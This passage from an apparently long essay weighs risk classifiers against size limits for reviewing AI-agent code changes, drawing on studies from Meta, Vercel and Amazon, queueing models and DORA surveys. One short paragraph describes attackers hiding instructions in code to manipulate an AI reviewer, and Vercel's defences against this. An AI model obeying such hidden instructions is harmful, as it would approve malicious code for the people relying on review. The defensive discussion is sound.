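Only one change caused an incident during the trial. The classifier had labelled it high-risk, and a person reviewed and approved it. Sending a dangerous change to a person doesn't ensure that they will see the danger.

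### Do people review risky changes better?

If reviewers spend less time on safe changes, they should have more time for dangerous ones. The best evidence on directing attention this way is a randomised trial at Meta, which Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues report in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*. The trial covered over 15,000 changes with risk scores in the top 5%. Meta assigned an extra reviewer to a random subset of these changes and warned their authors if they tried to merge without an expert's approval.

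These changes received 6% more comments, and authors abandoned them 13% more often. But reviewers spent only 1% more time looking at them, and the changes took only 0.45% longer from start to finish.

The number of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by nearly 10%, but this may not mean that the code was safer. Paraspatki and colleagues didn't measure incidents. The model also uses the author's test plan as an input, and the review tool that Liu and colleagues describe alerts authors when the plan is too short, so an author might lower the score by writing a longer plan without changing any code.

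Vercel's results are mixed. After Vercel stopped requiring approval for low-risk changes, 27.2% of reviews of high-risk changes raised security concerns, up from 6.3%. But people still rubber-stamped about 12% of high-risk changes, as they had before.

### Old incidents and new code

A risk model learns from past incidents, so it may misjudge code unlike anything in its training data. Abreu and colleagues warn that their models may become less accurate and need retraining. But when they tested the language model on changes from another part of Meta, which it hadn't trained on, stopping the riskiest 10% still caught 39% of incidents.

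Even after retraining, a threshold such as "the safest 50%" is relative. If agents made every change twice as dangerous, half the changes would still qualify once Meta had recalculated the percentiles. Retraining also gives the model no basis for flagging a third copy of the price-rounding function, because the model learns only from incidents and duplicate code rarely causes an outage on the day it merges.

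### Size as part of the risk

Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, give the strongest evidence that a change's size adds little to a model's ability to predict risk. They trained a model on 2,980 changes at Amazon's Prime Video, of which 149 had caused incidents. Its F1 score, which combines the share of risky changes it catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, was 0.846. The score was 0.848 when they left out measures of how much code had changed, and fell to 0.781 when they left out measures of the code's structure and complexity.

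However, Kurup and colleagues averaged these measures over the files in each change, which may have hidden much of the effect of size. A change that added ten lines to each of 50 files would count as ten lines rather than 500. Their paper also cites earlier research in which size and complexity were the strongest predictors of defects.

Companies that use risk to route changes still treat size as a warning sign. Meta's regression included size, and its review tool recommends smaller changes when a risky one is longer than 80% of others. Vercel labels any change with at least 100 files high-risk, regardless of its classifier's result. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that AI approves 19% of the customer service company's changes without a human reviewer, but the AI won't approve large changes and tells authors to split them.

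### When the reviewer shares the author's mistakes

An AI reviewer may accept the same false assumption that led an agent to make the wrong change. Rousseau describes an agent that was moving Rootly's feature flags to a new system and changed the wrong flag in the wrong system. The code was correct and the tests passed, but a feature stayed broken in Rootly's test environment for hours. He thinks no code review would have caught this and recommends having a separate agent write tests designed to break the code.

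People sometimes know things that aren't in the code. In a freeCodeCamp article, a developer described noticing that an agent had used an old login system that the team was trying to retire. The tests passed because both systems still held the customers' records. The developer remembered the rule about using the new system, and the timetable for the move was in a six-month-old chat thread.

An AI reviewer can also catch problems that people would miss. Intercom's reviewer flagged a one-line text change because the new wording contradicted a check elsewhere in the program. But prompting a general language model is a crude way to measure risk. When Kurup and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a few examples, it caught 78% of risky changes, but only 16% of its warnings were correct. About 1.5% of the changes it passed had caused incidents, compared with 5% of all changes. Newer models may do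 better.

An attacker can also hide instructions in the code to try to manipulate the AI reviewer. Vercel removes invisible characters from the text its classifier reads and never lets it approve changes from untrusted authors, but acknowledges that no single defence is certain to work. According to Stark, the AI at the software company Ona can approve a low-risk change, but a person always merges it. This keeps someone responsible for the change but doesn't require them to have read the code.

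### Safe changes that nobody has read

Even when each change is harmless, a large number of them can leave a team working in code it no longer recognises. Houck argues that review also teaches colleagues about the code, and that companies forget this when they treat it only as a search for defects. Adams and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off between automatic approval and this kind of learning. They say a network analysis shows that the trade-off is favourable so far, but they don't report the analysis, and they add that this could change as RADAR approves more changes.

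The loss is probably small when a bot deletes unused code, because a reviewer wouldn't have learned much from it. It is larger when a new feature skips human review because of a low risk score. Danjou (2026), in *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, supports reviewing changes according to their type but points out that AI reviewers can't answer whether the team should make a change at all. For example, a safe improvement to a feature that the shop plans to remove next month would pass all of RADAR's checks.

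### What a size limit still does

A team can use a risk score to choose which changes to read, but the score alone doesn't show them how to read a dangerous change of 3,000 lines. Meta has tried highlighting the parts of a diff that most influenced the score. Liu and colleagues found that the top two blocks of code covered the lines responsible for an outage 54% of the time, and made up 26% of the changed lines on average. Someone who read only those blocks would miss the cause nearly half the time, so splitting the change into parts that a person can read is still safer, provided each part makes sense by itself.

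Size limits also work without a record of past incidents. Meta trained its model on 1,981 incidents, but the online shop might have ten. The shop could write its own list of risky changes instead, but people disagree about what belongs on it. Camunda's *Monorepo DevOps Team Processes* lets configuration changes merge after only an AI review, whereas Rootly considers a one-line configuration change high-stakes if it takes effect immediately. With a size limit, everyone who follows the same counting rule gets the same number of lines, and an author can check that number before asking for a review.

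The shop could use both tests, with risk deciding whether a person needs to read a change and size deciding whether they reasonably can:

| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Merge after tests and an AI review, and have a person read a random sample | Someone who knows the code reads every line |
| Long | Check the rule behind it if there is one; otherwise split it or agree the design first | Split it before review, or arrange a longer review if it can't be split |

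The renaming belongs in the lower left and the access rule in the upper right. Neither a size test nor a risk test would catch a dangerous feature split into ten changes that each look short and safe, because both tests judge one change at a time.

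## How much throughput do size limits cost?

A size limit adds review time because it splits large changes into more reviews, each with its own overhead. Whether the team then finishes less work depends on how busy its reviewers already are and how much repair work the smaller reviews prevent later. None of the research below measures this trade-off directly, so any answer relies partly on calculations with assumed numbers.

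### Why neither extreme is cheapest

In *The Principles of Product Development Flow* (2009), the consultant Donald Reinertsen treats batch size as a balance between transaction costs and holding costs. Transaction costs are the same for a batch of any size. In code review, they include finding a reviewer, reading the description, recalling how the surrounding code works and running the tests. Holding costs grow with the size of the batch. The Scaled Agile Framework, a guide to organising software development, counts late feedback, late delivery and the ageing of unfinished work as holding costs.

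Suppose the online shop has 2,000 lines to review. Assume that each review has 15 minutes of overhead, and that delay and rework cost the project 20 minutes for every 100 lines in a batch:

| Lines per review | Overhead, minutes | Delay and rework, minutes | Total | Total if overhead is 5 minutes per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 20 | 320 | 120 |
| 200 | 150 | 40 | 190 | 90 |
| 400 | 75 | 80 | 155 | 105 |
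| 1,000 | 30 | 200 | 230 | 210 |
| 2,000 | 15 | 400 | 415 | 405 |

The totals form a U-shaped curve. With 15 minutes of overhead, the total is lowest near 400 lines, and reviews of 300 or 500 lines add only about five minutes to it, so the shop doesn't need to find the exact optimum.

The last column shows why the Scaled Agile Framework recommends automating builds and tests. When each batch takes less work to handle, smaller batches become the most efficient. Automation helps code review only up to a point, because faster tests don't help a reviewer remember how refunds work.

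In a blog post, Cook explains Reinertsen's idea with a game of guessing a two-digit number, where each digit costs €1 to guess. A player who guesses both digits at once pays €2. A player who guesses the first digit, and stops if it is wrong, pays €1.10 on average and has the same chance of winning. But if every guess also carries a tax of more than €9, guessing both digits together is cheaper. Similarly, a reviewer who rejects the first change in a stack saves colleagues from reading the rest, and the overhead of each review corresponds to the tax. Cook adds that people more often make batches too large than too small.

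### How long changes wait

The operations researcher John Little published a rule in 1961 that links the length of a queue to the time spent in it:

$$\text{average wait} = \frac{\text{average number waiting}}{\text{average number finished per day}}$$

If 200 changes are waiting for review and reviewers finish 40 a day, a change waits five days on average, according to Little's law. The law holds whatever order people review the changes in, as long as changes don't keep arriving faster than reviewers finish them.

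Splitting every change in two would put 400 changes in the queue. The wait would still be five days if reviewers then finished 80 a day, but it would be six and a quarter days if the extra overhead limited them to 64 a day.

A cap on the number of waiting changes shortens the queue. With at most 80 changes waiting and 40 finished a day, the wait falls to two days. The other 120 pieces of work still have to wait, but as unstarted tasks they have no code that could conflict with other changes.

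Confident Commit (2026), a newsletter from the testing company CircleCI, applies Little's law to agents in *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*. If a team finishes ten changes a week and has 20 in progress, each change takes two weeks. If agents let the team work on 40 at once and it still finishes ten a week, each takes four weeks. The newsletter points out that Little's law doesn't explain what limits the team's output, and that starting less work won't necessarily increase output.

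Queues also grow much faster than workloads. In the simplest mathematical model, with one reviewer and changes arriving at random, the average number of changes waiting or under review is

$$\frac{u}{1-u}$$

where $u$ is the share of her review hours that the work fills. At 80% there are four changes, at 90% nine and at 95% nineteen. This roughly matches the rule in Product Development 101's *Productivity in Product Development*, a summary of Reinertsen's book, that the queue doubles between 80% and 90% and doubles again by 95%. A little overhead can therefore cause a long delay if reviewers are already busy.

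### One review or ten?

To see how the costs compare with the benefits, suppose the shop can review a 2,000-line feature as one change or as ten changes of 200 lines. Every input here is assumed:

| Assumed input | Value |
|---|---|
| Size of the feature | 2,000 lines |
| Defects in it | 20 |
| Overhead of each review | 15 minutes |
| Reading speed | 300 lines an hour |
| Detection rate, one review of 2,000 lines | 40% |
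| Detection rate, ten reviews of 200 lines | 70% |

Reading takes 6.7 hours either way. One review adds a quarter of an hour of overhead and ten reviews add two and a half hours:

$$\frac{2000}{300} + 0.25 \approx 6.9 \text{ hours} \qquad\qquad \frac{2000}{300} + 10 \times 0.25 \approx 9.2 \text{ hours}$$

Reviewers find eight defects in the single review and 14 in the ten reviews. The shop therefore spends 135 more minutes to find six more, or 22.5 minutes per additional defect.

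The ten reviews take a third more time. A colleague who reviews code for ten hours a week would review about 2,200 lines instead of 2,900, or roughly a quarter less. If review used to take 60% of her available hours, it would now take 80%, and she could still keep up. But if it used to take 80%, it would now take 106%, and her queue would grow every week.

But the time to finish a feature also includes repairing the defects that review misses. If a defect takes an hour longer to fix after the merge than during review, the 12 defects that the single review misses add 12 hours, for a total of 18.9 hours including the review. The six that the ten reviews miss add six hours, for a total of 15.2. On these assumptions, the limit saves the shop almost four hours, even though review takes longer.

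### When the limit stops paying

The result depends mostly on the detection rates, which are the least certain inputs. Baum and colleagues' reviewers did better on a short change, but they also read it more slowly, and di Biase and colleagues found no clear gain from splitting. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time:

| Changed assumption | Extra minutes | Extra defects found | Minutes per extra defect |
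|---|---|---|---|
| None | 135 | 6 | 22.5 |
| Ten small reviews find 60% | 135 | 4 | 34 |
| Ten small reviews find 50% | 135 | 2 | 68 |
| Each review has 30 minutes of overhead | 270 | 6 | 45 |
| The author spends an hour splitting the work | 195 | 6 | 32.5 |
| The author spends an hour splitting, and small reviews can't reveal 5 of the 20 defects | 195 | 2.5 | 78 |
| The reviewer reads the single large change at 1,200 lines an hour | 435 | 6 | 72.5 |

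If finding a defect in review saves an hour, the limit saves time overall whenever the last column is below 60. The single review finds 40% of the defects. For the limit to save time, the ten reviews must find at least 51% if splitting the change takes no time, or 56% if it takes an hour.

The sixth row allows for defects that span several changes, such as the refund that one file calculates in cents and another pays in euros. The single review still finds eight of the 20 defects, but the ten small reviews now find 70% of only 15, or 10.5 on average. They would have to find 75% of those 15 to be worthwhile. If nine of the 20 defects spanned several changes, the small reviews would find fewer than the single review, and the extra time would be wasted. Rebasing a stack or rerunning its tests would also raise the figures.

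In the last row, the reviewer hurries through the large change in under two hours, at about the speed Baum and colleagues recorded for their longest change. This may be closer to what happens in practice. With the limit, she spends more than seven extra hours on the feature, mostly reading. If she finds the extra defects because she reads more slowly, the shop could get much of the benefit by giving her a full day for the large change.

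The model also treats all defects alike, although a misspelt message might take five minutes to fix later and a fault in the payment code might take weeks. A team that uses the same limit everywhere will spend too much time on some reviews, and its most dangerous code may justify a lower limit.

### Do small changes merge faster?

People often defend small changes by arguing that they merge sooner, which would offset some of the overhead. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi, 2022) tested this by measuring the time from opening to merging for 845,316 pull requests from 100 popular GitHub projects, ten for each of ten programming languages.

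The correlation between size and merge time was 0.26, where 0 means no tendency and 1 means that a larger change always takes longer. It ranged from 0.20 for TypeScript to 0.37 for Python, and hardly varied with the day of the week. Another 401,790 reviews from the tools Gerrit and Phabricator gave similar results. Small changes tend to merge slightly faster, since the correlation is positive in every language, but size accounts for only about 7% of the variation in how the changes rank by merge time. Kudrjavets and colleagues' conclusion that small changes do not merge faster is therefore not quite accurate.

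That is less surprising given how long changes wait. The median pull request had 22 lines and took about 17 hours to merge. At 300 lines an hour, reading 22 lines takes less than five minutes, so nearly all of that time must have gone to waiting, discussion and revision. A study of Linux that Kudrjavets and colleagues cite found that larger patches took longer to review but not longer to reach the shared code. The project also seems to matter. Pull requests in projects owned by Apple, Facebook, Microsoft and Square had about twice as many lines as those in the other projects, yet they merged about three hours sooner.

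The study has two limits. It covers only merged pull requests, so a huge one abandoned after three months doesn't count as slow. It also compares different pieces of work rather than the same work submitted whole and in parts. Reviewers may argue much longer over the first 20 lines of a large feature than over a simple 20-line bug fix.

Still, the result should worry a team that expects a size limit to speed it up. If ten dependent changes each take 17 hours to merge, and the author waits for each one to merge before sending the next, the feature takes about a week. Stacking the changes avoids this delay.

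### What DORA's surveys found

The best-known evidence for small batches comes from DORA, a research programme, part of Google Cloud since 2018, that surveys technology workers about their teams' practices and results. Gene Kim recalls in the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) that research in 2013 suggested that reliability required smaller and far more frequent deployments (releases of new code to users).

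*Accelerate* (2018), which Kim wrote with Nicole Forsgren and Jez Humble, argued that teams don't have to choose between speed and stability. Because batch size is hard to observe in software, the book used deployment frequency as a stand-in. This makes the book better evidence about releases than about changes sent for review, because a team can review its code 50 lines at a time and still release it once a year.

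The 2025 survey asked about batch size more directly, with three questions: how many lines the latest change contained, how many changes the team usually combines in one release, and how long a developer takes to finish one task. DORA combines the answers into a single score, which a team can improve by releasing more often, without shortening any of its changes.

In 2024, DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% rise in instability, which covers failed deployments and unplanned ones that follow an incident. In 2025, with nearly 5,000 respondents, DORA found that AI adoption was associated with higher throughput, but still with more instability. According to TechTarget, DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, was unsurprised that throughput recovered first, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and "stability kind of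 comes second".

In teams that worked in small batches, AI adoption was associated with a larger improvement in product performance and with less friction in people's work, but with a slightly smaller gain in how effective individuals felt. DORA considers this trade-off worthwhile, and thinks AI makes people feel effective partly by producing a lot of code quickly. The smaller gain may be how developers experience the throughput lost by working in small batches.

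DORA suspects that AI increases instability partly because large batches of code are harder to review. This is plausible, but DORA doesn't list instability among the outcomes that small batches improved, so its survey gives this explanation little support. DORA also tested whether instability matters less when AI lets teams repair faults quickly. It found no sign that it does, and unstable delivery was still associated with worse products and more burnout.

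These results come from comparing people who are similar in other respects, and DORA warns against reading them as proof of cause and effect. Teams that work in small batches may do better because they are better organised. The survey took place in June and July 2025, before much of the growth in agent-written changes.

DORA's latest report, *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), is mainly a guide to calculating the return on AI spending. It tells executives to expect a temporary fall in productivity, caused partly by a "verification tax", the time people spend checking generated code. InfoQ (2026) reports that DORA's advice includes automated testing and small batches. The report comes with a calculator, but DORA says companies need to adapt many of the assumptions, so the output, like the shop's 22.5 minutes, is not a measurement.

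### When approved changes wait for release

Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software, argues that review isn't what holds most teams back. It suggests counting the changes that have passed review but haven't yet reached users. The higher the count, it argues, the less likely it is that coding or review is the constraint. It says that 92% of teams deploy changes in batches rather than individually, and that faster review would make little difference to them. It doesn't give a source for the figure.

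The test is useful but too simple, because weekly releases can keep approved changes waiting without reducing the number that reach customers. Suppose the shop's reviewers approve 40 changes each working day and the shop releases everything on Friday evening. Monday's changes wait four days and Friday's don't wait at all, for an average of two days. By Little's law, about 80 approved changes are waiting at any time, and Octopus Deploy would conclude that review isn't the constraint. But every approved change goes out that week, so if reviewers approved 50 a day, customers would get 50 more changes a week.

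Now suppose reviewers approve 200 changes a week but the release team can handle only 150, so the backlog grows by 50 every week. Deployment is then the constraint, and the objection is right. A size limit would also reduce throughput less in this case, because the shop's reviewers could lose a quarter of their speed, as in the worked example, and customers would still receive just as many changes. A queue that keeps growing is therefore the better sign of a constraint.

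Feature flags also complicate the count, because Octopus Deploy includes changes that the team has deployed but not yet enabled. The shop's gift card code would stay disabled behind its flag because the feature wasn't finished, no matter how fast the shop could deploy.

Several companies have published figures that suggest a delay before the merge, when review takes place. Confident Commit draws on more than 22 million runs of automated checks from August 2026. It reports that activity on feature branches, which hold unmerged work, has grown by 40% since the first quarter, compared with 17% on main branches. An earlier report, CircleCI (2026), showed a similar gap in data from September 2025. According to Thoughtworks, which sponsored that report, the median team's activity rose by 15% on feature branches and fell by 7% on the main branch.

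These figures count test runs rather than changes, so an agent that corrects its code five times before the merge can trigger five runs on the feature branch and one on main. Even if more work is accumulating before the merge, the cause may be failing tests rather than slow reviewers. In the earlier report, only 70.8% of runs on main branches succeeded, the lowest rate in five years, though according to Confident Commit, success rates have since recovered.

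Other sources point to review itself as the bottleneck. The description of a talk by Harvey (2026), *AI is an Amplifier*, calls code review a bottleneck that engineering leaders need to get past. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery*, reports that teams in a JetBrains study described pressure on reviews. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* says that the median time in review rose by 441% across 22,000 developers. Faros AI sells tools for measuring engineering work, and its figure is far above the increases of about 60% that Chen and Stratton found, so the two may not measure the same thing. Octopus Deploy objects that this kind of evidence doesn't count the changes waiting after review. A team can settle the question for itself by tracking the queues before and after review for a few weeks.

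### Cheap writing and expensive reading

An agent reduces the cost of writing code but not the time a person needs to read it. This makes the same limit feel much more expensive. Assume that the shop's programmer needs 40 hours to write the 2,000-line feature by hand, or one hour to direct an agent that writes it:

| | Writing | Total with one review | Total with ten reviews | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
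| By hand | 40 hours | 46.9 hours | 49.2 hours | 5% |
| With an agent | 1 hour | 7.9 hours | 10.2 hours | 28% |

The limit adds two and a quarter hours in both cases. Few people would have noticed this when writing the code took a week. With an agent, those hours are more than a fifth of the whole job, and the programmer has to wait while her colleagues spend them.

Brodzinski, in *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI*, doubts that teams will accept this. He compared two similar projects at his company, one from before it used Claude and one in which Claude wrote all the code. The average change grew from 232 lines to 817 and the median from 66 to 210, while the share of very small changes fell from one in five to one in 20. He thinks programmers could easily tell the agent to work in smaller pieces but won't, because they gain speed now and the missed defects cause problems later. He claims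 in his title that his team now catches fewer bugs, but he measured only the size of changes and inferred the effect on bugs from the Cisco study.

Agents also change both of Reinertsen's costs. They reduce the time an author spends splitting code and rebasing a stack, which lowers the cost of each batch and favours small ones. But throwing away 2,000 lines used to mean losing a week's work, so authors had good reason to show a colleague the first part early. Now the agent can write another version by the afternoon, so the author risks little by sending everything at once.

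The reviewer can still lose hours on a large change. If she reads all 2,000 lines before deciding that the approach is wrong, she loses 6.9 hours and has to review a new version from the beginning. If she had seen the flaw in the first of ten small changes, she would have lost 0.9 hours. The small changes therefore save her six hours when the approach is wrong, but add 2.25 hours of overhead either way. On average, they save her time if the chance of a wrong approach is above 37.5%, even if they don't help her find more defects.

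If she would have noticed the flaw halfway through the large change, that threshold rises to about 84%. Discussing the design for half an hour before the agent starts would probably save her more time than either way of dividing the code. A faster agent wouldn't affect these thresholds, which depend only on the reviewer's time.
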